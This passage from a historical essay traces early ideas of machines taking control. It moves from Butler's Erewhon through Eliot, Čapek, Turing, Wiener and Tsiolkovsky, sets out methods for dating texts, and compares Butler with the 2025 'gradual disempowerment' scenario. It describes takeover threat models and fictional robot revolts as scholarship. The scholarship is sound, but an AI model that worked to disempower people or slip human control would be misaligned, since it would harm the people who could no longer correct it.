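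Several reviewers thought Butler was ridiculing Darwin. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin dated 11 May 1872, which his friend and biographer Jones (1919) printed in *Samuel Butler, Author of Erewhon*. He called the idea that machines would supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first developed it for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and had used it in *Erewhon* to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler (no relation). He had kept quiet about this partly because *Erewhon* already contained as much heresy as he thought it would bear.

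Samuel Butler repeated the denial publicly a month later, in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, dated 9 June 1872. He wrote that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He described the chapters on machines as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" but declined to name the book he was aiming at. The Victorian Web, a reference site on the period, identifies the target as William Paley, who argued from the design of a watch to the existence of God. That is a sensible guess, but Butler had told Darwin in his letter that he had Bishop Joseph Butler's book in mind.

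There are reasons to suspect that Butler exaggerated in these statements to Darwin. He admired Darwin, had just heard that people thought he was mocking Darwin, and wanted to put things right. Jones also prints a note in which Butler described his own letters as "always hasty, often insincere". For example, when the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace tried to interest him in spiritualism, Butler replied with a touching story about a dying friend, which he had apparently invented.

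But the evidence from before 1872 supports the same conclusion and is free of that motive. In October 1865 Butler told Darwin that he had "assumed another character" in another letter to *The Press*, a reply to a critic of his dialogue. The exchange is in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*. So he was in the habit of writing to that newspaper in assumed characters, and Cellarius was probably another of them.

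Butler also published the opposite view. In an article called "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), he treated machines as extra limbs, which are part of the person who uses them rather than rivals. The Victorian Web dates the article to 29 July 1865, four weeks after "The Mechanical Creation" came out in London. In *Erewhon* he attributed both views to Erewhonian writers, and the one who thinks of machines as limbs calls man a "machinate mammal". In the *Preface to the Revised Edition*, Butler said that his article on this second view had led him to a theory of heredity which he believed "to be quite sound", but he made no such claim for the idea that machines would take over.

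*The Other Darwin's Plots* describes Butler's early attitude as "sympathetically spoofing" Darwin's evolutionism, and that seems right. He enjoyed the argument but did not believe its conclusion. His letter is the earliest securely dated text to set out how machines might come to rule people, which makes him a precursor of those who later feared this, but by his own account he was not warning anyone.

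Butler's argument isn't bad just because he meant it as a joke. The joke needed a plausible argument to work, and he worked hard at that over nine years. A later reader can find the argument convincing and ignore his intentions, as Alan Turing may have done when he mentioned *Erewhon* while discussing machines taking control.

### Telling borrowing from coincidence

Several of the texts that followed resemble Butler's, and historians have four main ways of testing whether one author took an idea from another.

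The most basic test is whether the later author could have read the earlier text before writing. If not, borrowing is impossible and nothing else needs checking. Having had the chance to read it is only weak evidence of borrowing, since people don't read most of the books they could.

An acknowledgement is strong evidence of influence, as when Wells told his readers what he owed to Soddy. The lack of one is much weaker evidence of independence, because authors forget their sources, hide them or think them too obvious to name.

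Shared wording is also evidence of copying, and shared mistakes are the best evidence. Two people can easily reach the same true or natural conclusion separately, but they will seldom make the same arbitrary slip, misquote a sentence in the same way or choose the same peculiar example. Editors of ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from.

The last test is whether both authors had read a third, who could be the source of the similarity between them. This is the main difficulty with Victorian writing on machines and evolution, because after 1859 nearly everyone who wrote about either subject had encountered Darwin's ideas. Skinner's requirements for influence largely overlap with these tests.

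Butler once made this kind of inquiry himself, into a text that Darwin had published. In November 1879 Darwin published an English translation of an essay by the German writer Ernst Krause about Darwin's grandfather Erasmus. In the preface he vouched for the translation's accuracy and noted that Krause's article had come out before Butler's new book, *Evolution Old and New*. Yet the last sentence of the translation looked to Butler like an attack on his book. According to Jones, Butler sent to Germany for the original, learned enough German to read it, and found that it lacked the last six pages of the English version. He concluded that someone had revised the article after his book appeared, and Darwin admitted the revision.

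Butler also concluded that Darwin had concealed the change on purpose. Jones, who later obtained Darwin's papers on the affair from his son, says Butler was wrong. Darwin had thought of mentioning the revision, then forgot that he had thought of it. The comparison of the texts was sound, but Butler could not learn from it why Darwin had not mentioned the revision.

### *Erewhon* and *The Coming Race*

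In *The Coming Race*, which Edward Bulwer-Lytton published anonymously in 1871, a man climbs down a mine and discovers an underground people called the Vril-ya. They command a force named vril, which can heal, power aircraft or kill at a touch, and automata do much of their work. *Erewhon*, published anonymously less than a year later, is also about a traveller who stumbles on a hidden society with strange ideas about machines. The Victorian Web calls the two plots "strikingly similar" and attributes *Erewhon*'s immediate success to readers who took it for another book by the same author.

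Jones partly agrees. He thinks rumours about Bulwer-Lytton must have been going round, and that reviewers probably had Bulwer-Lytton in mind. He says demand fell by 90 per cent when a literary weekly, *The Athenaeum*, revealed that *Erewhon* was by an unknown writer. So Butler had something to defend, because people were crediting his success to another man's book and some might have supposed he had copied it.

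In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler replied that he had finished the book, apart from the last twenty pages and a few scattered sentences, before the first advertisement for *The Coming Race* appeared. A friend showed him an early advertisement and suggested that the book was probably similar to his. Butler took his manuscript to a well-known publisher on 1 May 1871 and went abroad. The publisher turned it down, and he left it alone for six or seven months. While in an out-of-the-way part of Italy, he saw neither *The Coming Race* nor any review of it. After he came home, he avoided the book until he had returned his last proofs, then read it with pleasure and was surprised at "the many little points of similarity".

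Newspaper advertisements provide an outside check on Butler's date of 1 May. Author Wars' *The Coming Race*, a bibliographic record, lists a two-line announcement in the *Manchester Guardian* on 22 April 1871, which gave the title and said that the book would appear shortly. On 15 May the same newspaper carried the publisher's notice "This day is published". Butler's date falls nine days after the first advertisement and two weeks before the second.

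The sequence fits Butler's story well. A friend could have seen the announcement in late April, which would have given Butler a reason to hurry to a publisher. If he handed over the manuscript on 1 May, he cannot have copied from the book, which did not go on sale for another fortnight. The two-line notice contained nothing worth copying except the title.

The 1 May date rests on Butler's word alone. The advertisements establish when *The Coming Race* came out, but not when Butler finished or delivered his own manuscript. His later *Preface to the Revised Edition* names the publisher as Chapman & Hall and gives the same day, but he says there that he took the date from his earlier preface, so it isn't independent evidence. Jones confirms the rejection and adds that the novelist George Meredith advised it as the publisher's reader. A dated entry in the firm's own records would be proper proof.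 Without one, the best argument for 1 May is that Butler published the date only thirteen months later, when people at the firm could remember. But he had not named the firm in 1872, which made it less likely that anyone there would correct him.

His memory of such things was imperfect. In 1901 he wrote that early in 1872 he had taken the book to Trübner, who finally published it. But in a letter of 18 December 1871, which Jones prints, he told his friend Miss Savage that Trübner had the manuscript "again" and had not even looked at it the first time. The preface of 1872 deserves more trust than the recollections of 1901 because he wrote it much closer to the events.

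The same letter to Miss Savage shows that Butler was still changing the text, as he had just toned down a description of an organ that she disliked. The first proofs reached him around February 1872, so he could have added things to his book for about nine months after *The Coming Race* came out. We have only his word that he had not read Bulwer-Lytton and added nothing from him.

This uncertainty doesn't affect the chapters on machines. Butler had published their main idea in Christchurch in 1863 and an enlarged version in London in 1865, and he noted that readers could find both at the British Museum. The 1863 newspaper shows that he had the idea at least eight years before *The Coming Race* was published. It is the strongest evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on Butler's honesty, his memory or the post from Italy.

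Both authors could draw on a long tradition of imaginary voyages. The Victorian Web traces Bulwer-Lytton's underground setting to a 1741 novel by Ludvig Holberg and his winged people to a 1750 novel by Robert Paltock. Both men also had Darwin's theory in mind. These shared sources account for the similar plots, and Butler's claim to have worked independently is very probably true. Nobody seems to have asked whether Bulwer-Lytton had seen Butler's article in the *Reasoner*. He could have, but he imagined a living race that keeps machines as servants, which is not what Butler had written about.

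### George Eliot's machines

George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a set of essays by an invented narrator, Theophrastus. In "Shadows of the Coming Race", he describes a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and instantly rejects the light ones. He imagines that machines will one day draw the right conclusions, and that an automaton will later find true premises. His friend Trost replies that machines are our slaves and will cease when we do, because they need us to look after them, but Theophrastus is "not so sure of that".

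He supposes that a machine might eventually find its own materials, repair its own wear and reproduce "by some process of fission or budding". He says natural selection would then take over and "must drive men altogether out of the field". The machines' lack of consciousness would even be an advantage, since he considers consciousness a useless burden.

In Butler's 1863 letter, people survive as servants because machines cannot breed without them. Eliot's narrator takes the argument further by imagining machines that can reproduce without people, and humanity dies out. Trost's objection is almost exactly what Butler had offered as a comfort. The essay's title points to Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race*, but its content is closer to *Erewhon*.

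Eliot could easily have read Butler. The first edition of *Erewhon* sold out in about three weeks, and the reviews were good. She did not acknowledge him, though her title openly refers to Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race*. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the literary scholar Helen Small calls the debt to Bulwer-Lytton evident and leaves Butler out of her account. The passages Small quotes from Eliot share no distinctive phrase with Butler's letter and none of his odd examples, such as the watch that drives out the clock.

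Eliot also had many other sources, Darwin being the obvious one for natural selection. Small reports the scholar Ian Duncan's view that Eliot drew less on Darwin than on an older theory, recently made popular by the physicist John Tyndall, that life is continuous with the formation of minerals. That would explain why the machines in the essay reproduce through "internal molecular movements". Eliot was looking at real machines as well. According to *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024), her device for drawing the right conclusion referred to the economist William Jevons's "Logical Piano", and she had seen other instruments on visits to laboratories.

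The dates rule out Bulwer-Lytton as the source of Butler's machine chapters, but they don't rule out that Eliot had *Erewhon* in mind. Her essay resembles it closely enough to suggest she might have. Still, Darwin, Tyndall, Jevons and her acknowledged debt to Bulwer-Lytton are enough to explain the essay without *Erewhon*.

Butler might naturally have complained, since he was quick to suspect copying and his quarrel with Darwin began in 1879. Jones records no charge against Eliot in his account of *Erewhon*'s reception and the quarrel, though he follows the quarrel down to the footnotes. Butler may have complained about her elsewhere in his letters or notebooks, so the question is open. An accusation would show only that he saw the resemblance, not that she had read him.

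Small spends more time on another possible source, the German philosopher Ernst Kapp, whose 1877 book, now available in English as *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology*, explained tools as projections of human organs. Small finds "tantalizing points of overlap" with Eliot's essay but draws cautious conclusions from them. There is no record that Eliot owned the book or commented on it, and it isn't in the catalogue of the library she shared with her partner, G. H. Lewes. Eliot and Kapp did share a source in Ludwig Feuerbach. Eliot had translated his *The Essence of Christianity* in the 1850s, and his idea that people project their own nature onto God strongly influenced Kapp. Butler's article on machines as limbs resembles Kapp's work more closely, but Butler published it twelve years before Kapp's book.

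As with Butler, it is doubtful that Eliot was warning anyone. Small reads the essay as a parody of people who argue about the future. Theophrastus, the narrator, generalizes from what a coin-weighing machine can do to what all machines will do, Trost is just as carried away by his optimism, and Eliot lets neither of them win. James Buzard worried that Eliot might really be looking forward to the end of "self-important humanity". Small replies that this ignores the dialogue form and how comically extreme both speakers are, and her reading is more convincing. Theophrastus does assert that machines will drive people out, but he is a character, and Trost calls him an incurable dilettante.

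### Two stories after the First World War

By 1919 the idea had reached popular magazines. In *The Mind Machine* (Williams, 1919), published in the American *All-Story Weekly*, a laboratory chemist in a cave in the Sierra Nevada writes down why civilisation collapsed. In the story's 1934, a single company supplies power to New York and most other cities, and nearly everyone approves. Dr David Evans warns the company, but nobody listens. The website HILOBROW, which reissued the story in 2026, introduces it as "generally considered the first work" about a dystopia caused by a rogue artificial intelligence.

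Machines already threaten to rule people in *Erewhon*, but the people act in time. Williams may well have been the first in fiction to show the disaster taking place. The story falls short as a warning of technological extinction because humanity survives. An official commission presents the chemist's paper as a historical document after a breakdown of nearly fifty years, and by then the world has a union of nations and a final peace.

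Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, has no such happy frame. A factory makes artificial workers, for whom the play introduced the word "robot", and sells them worldwide. They revolt and kill every human being except one. They cannot reproduce, and the secret of making them is lost, so humans and robots both seem doomed until two robots fall in love and the last man sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. The play goes well beyond Williams's story by having humanity destroyed by its own technology. But it is a play with a symbolic ending, so it doesn't prove that Čapek expected anything like this to happen.

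Unlike the machines of Butler and Eliot, Čapek's robots are made in a factory from a living substance and look like people, so they descend from *Frankenstein* as much as from *Erewhon*. Čapek very probably took nothing from Williams. He could in principle have seen an American pulp magazine within a year or so, but there is no sign that he did, and the two plots share little beyond the theme. Both men wrote around the end of the First World War, having recently watched industry make killing efficient. Williams opens his story with the signing of the peace, on a date a few weeks after the magazine went on sale, and Čapek was writing in a country that the war had just created.

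### Did Butler anticipate "gradual disempowerment"?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument that sounds much like the letter of 1863. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future for good through many small steps, none of which anyone would recognise as a takeover. They set aside the more common fear that an AI system will turn on its makers and suddenly take over.

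They first explain why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present. Part of the reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that these systems cannot work without people. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed, and the incentive to look after them weakens. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

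Anyone who resists this process, such as a firm or country that insists on human oversight, loses ground to competitors. Using one system to correct another can make things worse. If governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder version people stay rich but have no say, while in the worse one they cannot afford land, energy or food, and may die out.

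Much of this is already in Butler. His machines win gradually and without a fight, because people find them useful. He sees that the danger comes from human choices, and that by the time anyone proposes stopping, people may be unable or unwilling to. The last line of his argument, about a race "absolutely acquiescent" in its bondage, would fit in a discussion of the 2025 paper.

On the central point, however, the two arguments reach opposite conclusions. Butler argues that machines will always treat us well because they need us. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions treat us well because they need us, and that AI will end that need. Butler came close to this argument when he admitted that machines might one day reproduce without help and that it was in humans' interest to bring this about, but he did not ask how machines would treat us afterwards. Eliot's narrator did ask, and his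 answer is closer to Kulveit and colleagues'.

Butler's letter also doesn't mention wages, taxes, voting or armies, or firms and countries having to adopt machines because their rivals have. These topics make up most of the 2025 argument. Butler proposes destroying every machine, while Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI systems may own and decide, taxing AI revenue and coordinating between countries. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

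Butler's warning and the gradual scenarios may share a weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, calls them a new class and finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Butler assumed the same when he called the supremacy of machines simply a question of time. He traced the development of machines from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* and saw no reason for it to stop.

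Butler is an unusually close precursor of gradual disempowerment. He described people sliding willingly into subjection, although he said he didn't mean it, and unlike Skinner's invented founders, he would have recognised that description as his own. He did not have the argument about why institutions serve people, and reading it into his remarks about kindly machines would reverse their meaning.

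There is no sign that the later authors borrowed from Butler. Kulveit and colleagues do not cite him, and the earliest forerunner they discuss is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which includes a scenario in which evolution slowly erodes our core values. They build mainly on recent work in economics and AI research, which is enough to account for what they wrote. Butler could still have influenced them indirectly, through Turing and Turing's readers, and a reference list would not show that.

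## How is an undated or unpublished warning dated?

Butler's letter is easy to date because a newspaper printed it with the date. Works by three later writers are harder to date. The British mathematician Alan Turing typed a lecture about machines taking control and left it undated. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote an essay that a newspaper commissioned but didn't print. The Russian schoolteacher and rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky paid printers to print some of his ideas about the future of humanity and left others in manuscript.

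### Evidence on the page and around it

A reference to a dated event sets an earliest possible date for the passage that contains it. This helps to date part of Bostrom's paper, but such references are often no help. Near the end of his lecture Turing mentions Galileo and Butler's *Erewhon*, so on that evidence he could have written the passage at any time after 1872. The absence of a reference is even weaker evidence, since people writing in 1952 did not have to mention anything that happened that year.

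Letters are usually better evidence, because people date them for the recipient without thinking of later disputes. A letter that encloses or discusses a text shows that some version of the text existed by the letter's date, but seldom that the surviving copy is the same version.

If the warning was a talk, the host may have kept minutes, programmes or recordings. Allan Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004), which draws on transcripts that BBC typists made from the recordings, dates Turing's radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" to 15 May 1951. A reviewer discussed the talk in the BBC's magazine *The Listener* on 24 May, and Christopher Strachey, then a schoolteacher, wrote to Turing that he had just been listening to it. Different people made these records for different reasons, so the date is not in serious doubt.

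Unlike a transcript, a script records only what the speaker planned to say. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016), Allan Jones notes that Turing's script introduced one mathematician as "well known" and that someone then crossed the words out.

The paper and typing can date a particular copy. A watermark may show when a mill made the sheet, and a damaged letter on a typewriter can link an undated page to dated ones from the same machine. But a typist can copy an old lecture onto new paper, so this evidence cannot establish how early the words were written.

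Page numbers and handwritten notes may also have been added later. The archive at King's College, Cambridge, holds a typescript of Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence in a ring binder that belonged to his mother, Sara. The typescript's pages carry two sets of numbers, 2 to 40 and 146 to 184, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *Computing machinery and intelligence*. The second set suggests that someone placed the article in a longer compilation. The Centre for Scientific Archives' *Turing Alan Mathison Supplement* (2024) records that many of the biographical papers from Sara Turing's estate have notes or corrections in her hand. Turing's friend Robin Gandy wrote "Turing's typed draft" on another undated typescript, listed in the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/C/11*. His note is good evidence of who typed it, but not of when it was typed.

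Libraries and copyright offices can supply a latest possible date for printed matter. Many libraries stamped a book with the day it arrived, and copyright offices recorded when they received the copies the law required. An author can't easily alter such a record. The stamp may be months later than publication, though, and typescripts rarely have one. Publishers' ledgers can show when a manuscript came in and when the printed book went on sale, so Chapman & Hall's records would help date Butler's manuscript. Authors who pay for their own printing have no publisher, so historians have to rely on the printer's bills and the details printed on the pamphlet.

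The author's later recollection, or a relative's, is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. In her 1959 memoir of her son, reissued by Cambridge University Press as Sara Turing (2012), *Alan M. Turing*, she gives the right day for his May 1951 broadcast but calls it the second talk in the series, when it was the third. She made this mistake within eight years of the broadcast, even though she had listened to it at his house.

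### Turning evidence into an interval

Each piece of evidence sets an earliest possible date for the text, a latest possible date, or both. Historians combine them by taking the latest of the earliest dates and the earliest of the latest dates. If one letter shows that a text existed by June 1950 and another shows that it existed by March 1950, the latest possible date is March. If the combined earliest date falls after the combined latest date, either some of the evidence is wrong or it refers to different versions of the text.

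One text is certainly older than another only if its latest possible date comes before the other's earliest possible date. Suppose text A dates from between January 1950 and December 1952, and text B from between June 1951 and June 1953. Both could date from 1952, in either order. The midpoints of these ranges depend on which letters and stamps happen to survive, so A's earlier midpoint doesn't show that A came first.

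Some date ranges are very wide. Wiener's papers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) include an essay by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, *The Evolutionary Cycle from Man to Machine*, which the catalogue lists as undated. Wiener died in 1964, so Clarke had probably written it by then, but that date alone can't show whether the essay came before or after any given work from the 1950s.

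By contrast, the typed notes of a discussion with Turing at Manchester University, now online as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, have the date "Thursday, 27th October, 1949" in their heading. The year is probably right, because 27 October fell on a Thursday in 1949 and didn't do so again until 1955.

### Turing's "heretical theory"

In the lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing argued against the claim that nobody can make a machine that thinks. He proposed that a fairly simple machine could learn from experience with a teacher's guidance. If such machines were possible, he thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control".

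The King's College archive has three copies. The Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/4* describes two of them, a typescript with pages numbered 1 to 10 and a carbon copy numbered 96 to 101. *AMT/B/20* describes the third, on six sheets, which the 1977 and 1985 catalogues left out. The third copy could be the original of the carbon copy, which also has six pages, and comparing the two could test this. The carbon copy's page numbers imply that it was part of a longer document. That document may have been Sara Turing's, since she included the lecture in her memoir, in which case somebody could have typed the carbon copy after her son's death.

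All three copies are catalogued as "c. 1951". The "c." stands for *circa*, or "about", and means the date is an archivist's estimate. The National Archives' record for *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* has the same date, but it describes the same six sheets and refers readers to the King's copies, so it is not independent evidence.

The archive describes the text as a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. Jack Copeland, who edited it for *The Essential Turing*, also dates it "c.1951". He explains that the '51 Society was a BBC radio discussion programme that ran for several years and was named after the year it first aired. The date seems to rest mainly on that name. If so, the evidence is weak, because a speaker could have addressed the '51 Society in 1953.

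*The Fifty-One Society* (Coles and Smith, 2006) draws on the programme's files in the BBC's Written Archives. The society first met on 18 October 1951 and made its first broadcast on 1 November. Turing therefore can't have spoken to it before 18 October, and he died on 7 June 1954. That leaves nearly 32 months, of which the first ten and a half weeks fall in 1951. If every day were equally likely, the chance that he gave the talk in 1951 would be about 8 per cent.

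Some dates in the interval are more likely than others. Turing spoke about thinking machines on the radio in 1951 and again in a panel discussion on 14 January 1952. The police charged him with gross indecency early that year, and the BBC may have been less keen to invite him afterwards. These are reasons to prefer the beginning of the interval, but they don't justify dropping the "c.", because we can't tell whether Turing gave the lecture before or after the January panel. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, omits the "c." and lists the lecture under 1951.

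It is also uncertain whether the BBC broadcast the talk. Allan Jones says in his 2004 article that the panel was Turing's only computer-related broadcast after the May 1951 series. His later list of BBC talks whose texts survive includes the series and the panel but no talk to the '51 Society. The BBC may not have used the recording, or Jones may have missed a regional programme. The society kept agendas and minutes, and many of its files survive, so an entry with Turing's name may still turn up there or in the *Radio Times*.

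All this evidence dates only the occasion. Turing could have written the text earlier for some other purpose, and its contents don't rule that out, because he had been making similar points for years. In a 1948 report, he discussed people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power.

The lecture first reached print in 1959, in Sara Turing's memoir. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, writes in *Turing Sources* that Turing's *Collected Works* omitted it and that it reappeared in *Machine Intelligence 15* in 1999 and later in *The Essential Turing*. The bibliographic database dblp dates the 1999 reprint, Copeland's *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*, to 1995, which is probably the year of the conference the volume came from.

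The broadcast of 15 May 1951 provides a firm date for a warning by Turing. In it he said that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and he called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote". But he spoke mainly of humiliation, and he suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by switching off the power. His statement that machines should be expected to take control appears only in the lecture.

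Turing did not conclude independently of Butler that machines would take control. He openly acknowledged the source, writing that they would do so "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". He had also listed the novel's chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 article, where he misdated the book to 1865, so he knew it before the '51 Society existed. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens and thought it had possibly set him thinking about intelligent machines.

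The mechanism in the lecture is Turing's own. In Butler's letter, machines improve slowly because people keep choosing the more useful ones, whereas Turing expected machines to learn for themselves and overtake people quickly. He took the outcome from Butler, or at least recognised it there.

### Wiener's essay for the *New York Times*

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, invited Wiener, who had published *Cybernetics* the year before, to describe "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* gives the fullest account of the drafts. Markel turned down the first and asked for another. After receiving the second, the newspaper asked for a copy of the first so its editors could combine the best of both. Wiener declined because it would be too much trouble.

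Freethink describes the newspaper's request for material to combine with Wiener's second draft as a second rejection, but the editors had not quite rejected it. John Markoff, who reported the story for the *New York Times* in 2013, dated the request to August 1949, so Wiener had finished the draft by then. The letters date the essay far more precisely than its contents could.

The first draft seems to be lost. According to dusan (2013), in *Norbert Wiener*, a post on the website Monoskop, Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper, found the second in Wiener's papers at MIT in December 2012. The *New York Times* printed long extracts from it in May 2013, almost 64 years after Wiener wrote it. MIT has put a scan of the eight-page typescript online.

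It is not clear why MIT labels the scan of Wiener's (1949) *The Machine Age* "version 3". io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* says that the newspaper asked for a rewrite and then "another", which would allow for three drafts. Wiener may instead have revised the second draft before he sent it, or an archivist may have been numbering the copies in the folder. Until someone explains the label, it is safest to describe the surviving text as the last known version, from the summer of 1949.

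In the essay, Wiener warned that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else. He compared the machines to the genie in the bottle and to the magic paw in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a father's wish through his son's death. He foresaw factories with almost no workers and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He also thought that giving learning machines more independence would make them more able to defy people. Wiener ends the essay by saying that people can be humble and live well with the help of machines, "or we can be arrogant and die".

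This is a clear and serious warning that people could lose control of their machines. It warns of human extinction only if "die" is meant literally, and the word may be rhetoric, since Wiener mostly describes unemployment and wishes that go wrong.

Wiener finished the essay at least two years before Turing could have addressed the '51 Society, so the two intervals don't overlap and Wiener wrote first. But Turing's lecture was published first. It was in print by 1959, while Wiener's essay did not appear until 2013. Wiener's ideas reached the public sooner by other routes. In 1950 he published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book on automation that also explored the risk that machines would dehumanise people, according to BeyondTHC's repost of Markoff's article. He spoke on the BBC about machines and unemployment on 30 April 1951, two weeks before Turing's talk.

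Wiener, like Turing, knew Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule people, and he began a 1959 speech to American scientists with it. The two men therefore can't count as wholly independent discoverers of that idea.

### Tsiolkovsky's pamphlets and manuscripts

Tsiolkovsky, a teacher in the provincial town of Kaluga who worked out much of the theory of space rockets, paid local printers to issue dozens of his pamphlets, including *The Monism of the Universe* (1925) and *The Will of the Universe* (1928). These are fairly easy to date because the title pages give a year, and Soviet printers also had to state the censor's permit number and the print run, which a historian can compare with official records. Many of his philosophical essays stayed in manuscript, and the Soviet authorities, who honoured him for his work on rockets, let few of them into print for decades after his death.

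The most important manuscript here is "The Planets Are Occupied by Living Beings", which Vladimir Lytkin, Ben Finney and Liudmila Alepko brought to the attention of English-speaking readers in a 1995 article on Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence. They cite it from the archive of the space museum in Kaluga and give its year as 1933. In the manuscript, Tsiolkovsky reports that people deny there are intelligent beings elsewhere because such beings would have visited the Earth and would have given some sign of their existence. He answers that humanity is not yet ready for contact.

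The physicist Enrico Fermi asked roughly "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, and the puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox. Nobody wrote the question down at the time. Decades later, one of his companions remembered that they had been talking about a *New Yorker* cartoon about flying saucers. The magazine printed that cartoon on 20 May 1950, which made his memory useful for dating the conversation.

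Tsiolkovsky died in September 1935, so if the manuscript is his, he wrote it at least fourteen years before Fermi's lunch, even if the 1933 date is wrong. But he attributed the objection to other people, so he was not the first to think of it. His own contribution was the explanation, which resembles what astronomers since the 1970s have called the zoo hypothesis, the idea that advanced beings know about us and leave us alone.

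Tsiolkovsky expected humanity to survive forever by moving from one sun to another as each burned out. He did not suggest that civilisations are silent because they destroy themselves. In *The Monism of the Universe* he imagined that mature beings painlessly end the imperfect life on most planets and leave a few, like the Earth, to develop by themselves. This is a kind of extinction, but he approved of it and did not present it as a threat to people. His texts make him a precursor in the debate about silent civilisations, but they don't support any claim that he warned of technological extinction.

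### How much priority can an unread text earn?

A person can be the first to state an idea in a text that nobody prints. Wiener made a reasonable effort to publish his essay, writing it twice for one of the most widely read newspapers in the United States, but it did not appear because the editors could not assemble a version they liked. If only printed texts count, editors and executors decide who was first. Turing's unprinted lecture is a stronger case for counting unpublished texts, because he apparently read it to a room of well-informed people.

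There are also good arguments against dating a warning from when it was written. On Merton's account, scientists earn recognition by giving their work to everyone, which an unpublished text does not do. Nobody can criticise an unpublished text either. When Wiener repeated his warnings in public in 1959 and 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will of its own. Wiener's 1949 essay had also used the image of a genie, but it got no such answer because it was still unpublished.

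Crediting unread texts also favours the famous. Sara Turing kept her son's papers and MIT kept Wiener's, but the heirs of an unknown engineer who typed the same thoughts in 1949 would probably have thrown them away. Fraud is also a risk, because a private typescript is much easier to backdate than a newspaper. A claim based on an unpublished text should therefore rest on evidence from outside the author's control, such as the newspaper's letters to Wiener.

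The case against seems stronger for warnings, because warning involves telling somebody. It is fair to credit Wiener with having the thought by August 1949, as long as the date of publication is also given. Credit for warning the public should go to his 1950 book and 1959 speech, which people could read, hear and dispute.

An unread text is still useful for studying independent discovery, since nobody can have borrowed from it. People who reached Wiener's conclusions between 1949 and 2012 did so without reading this essay, although many had read his books.

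## Who first described an intelligence explosion, and which date counts?

An intelligence explosion is the runaway improvement expected once machines can design better machines. Neither Turing's lecture nor Wiener's essay describes machines doing that. People now mostly use the phrase for AI systems taking over AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next.

The idea has four parts: machines can build machines more capable than themselves; the new machines are also better builders, so the process reinforces itself; people fall behind and cannot catch up; and the outcome may be human extinction.

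Machines could build better machines without causing an intelligence explosion. If a machine takes two years to design its successor, and each successor takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of improvements would be over within four years. But if the easy improvements run out and each design takes twice as long as the last, progress becomes very slow, even though every machine is better than the one that designed it.

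### Campbell's story

In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a story in the August issue of the American magazine *Amazing Stories*, the machines of the year 2538 do all the work. Only two million people remain, most of them occupied with games and adventure. When invaders from another star attack the Earth, the machines look for a defence by spending a day building F-1, which holds everything that people and machines have learned. F-1 builds F-2, which announces that F-1 has burnt out its generators and isn't worth repairing, because "my type is better". F-2 then makes a being of pure force, which attacks F-2 and has to be destroyed. A second such being grows far beyond F-2 and sends the invaders home.

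John W. Campbell's story clearly describes machines that build better machines and improve much faster than living things evolve. Humanity also dies out, but invaders kill it while the machines fight to save it, so the extinction does not result from the machines' improvement. Campbell was not warning anyone, and one of the last two men even decides that the change is for the best.

### Von Neumann's critical size

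The Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann came to the subject through a puzzle about reproduction, which he presented in September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behaviour in California. He explained in *General and Logical Theory of Automata* that a machine must contain a complete description of any machine it makes, and the equipment to carry out that description. So one would expect the offspring to be simpler than the parent. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods evolution has made them more complicated.

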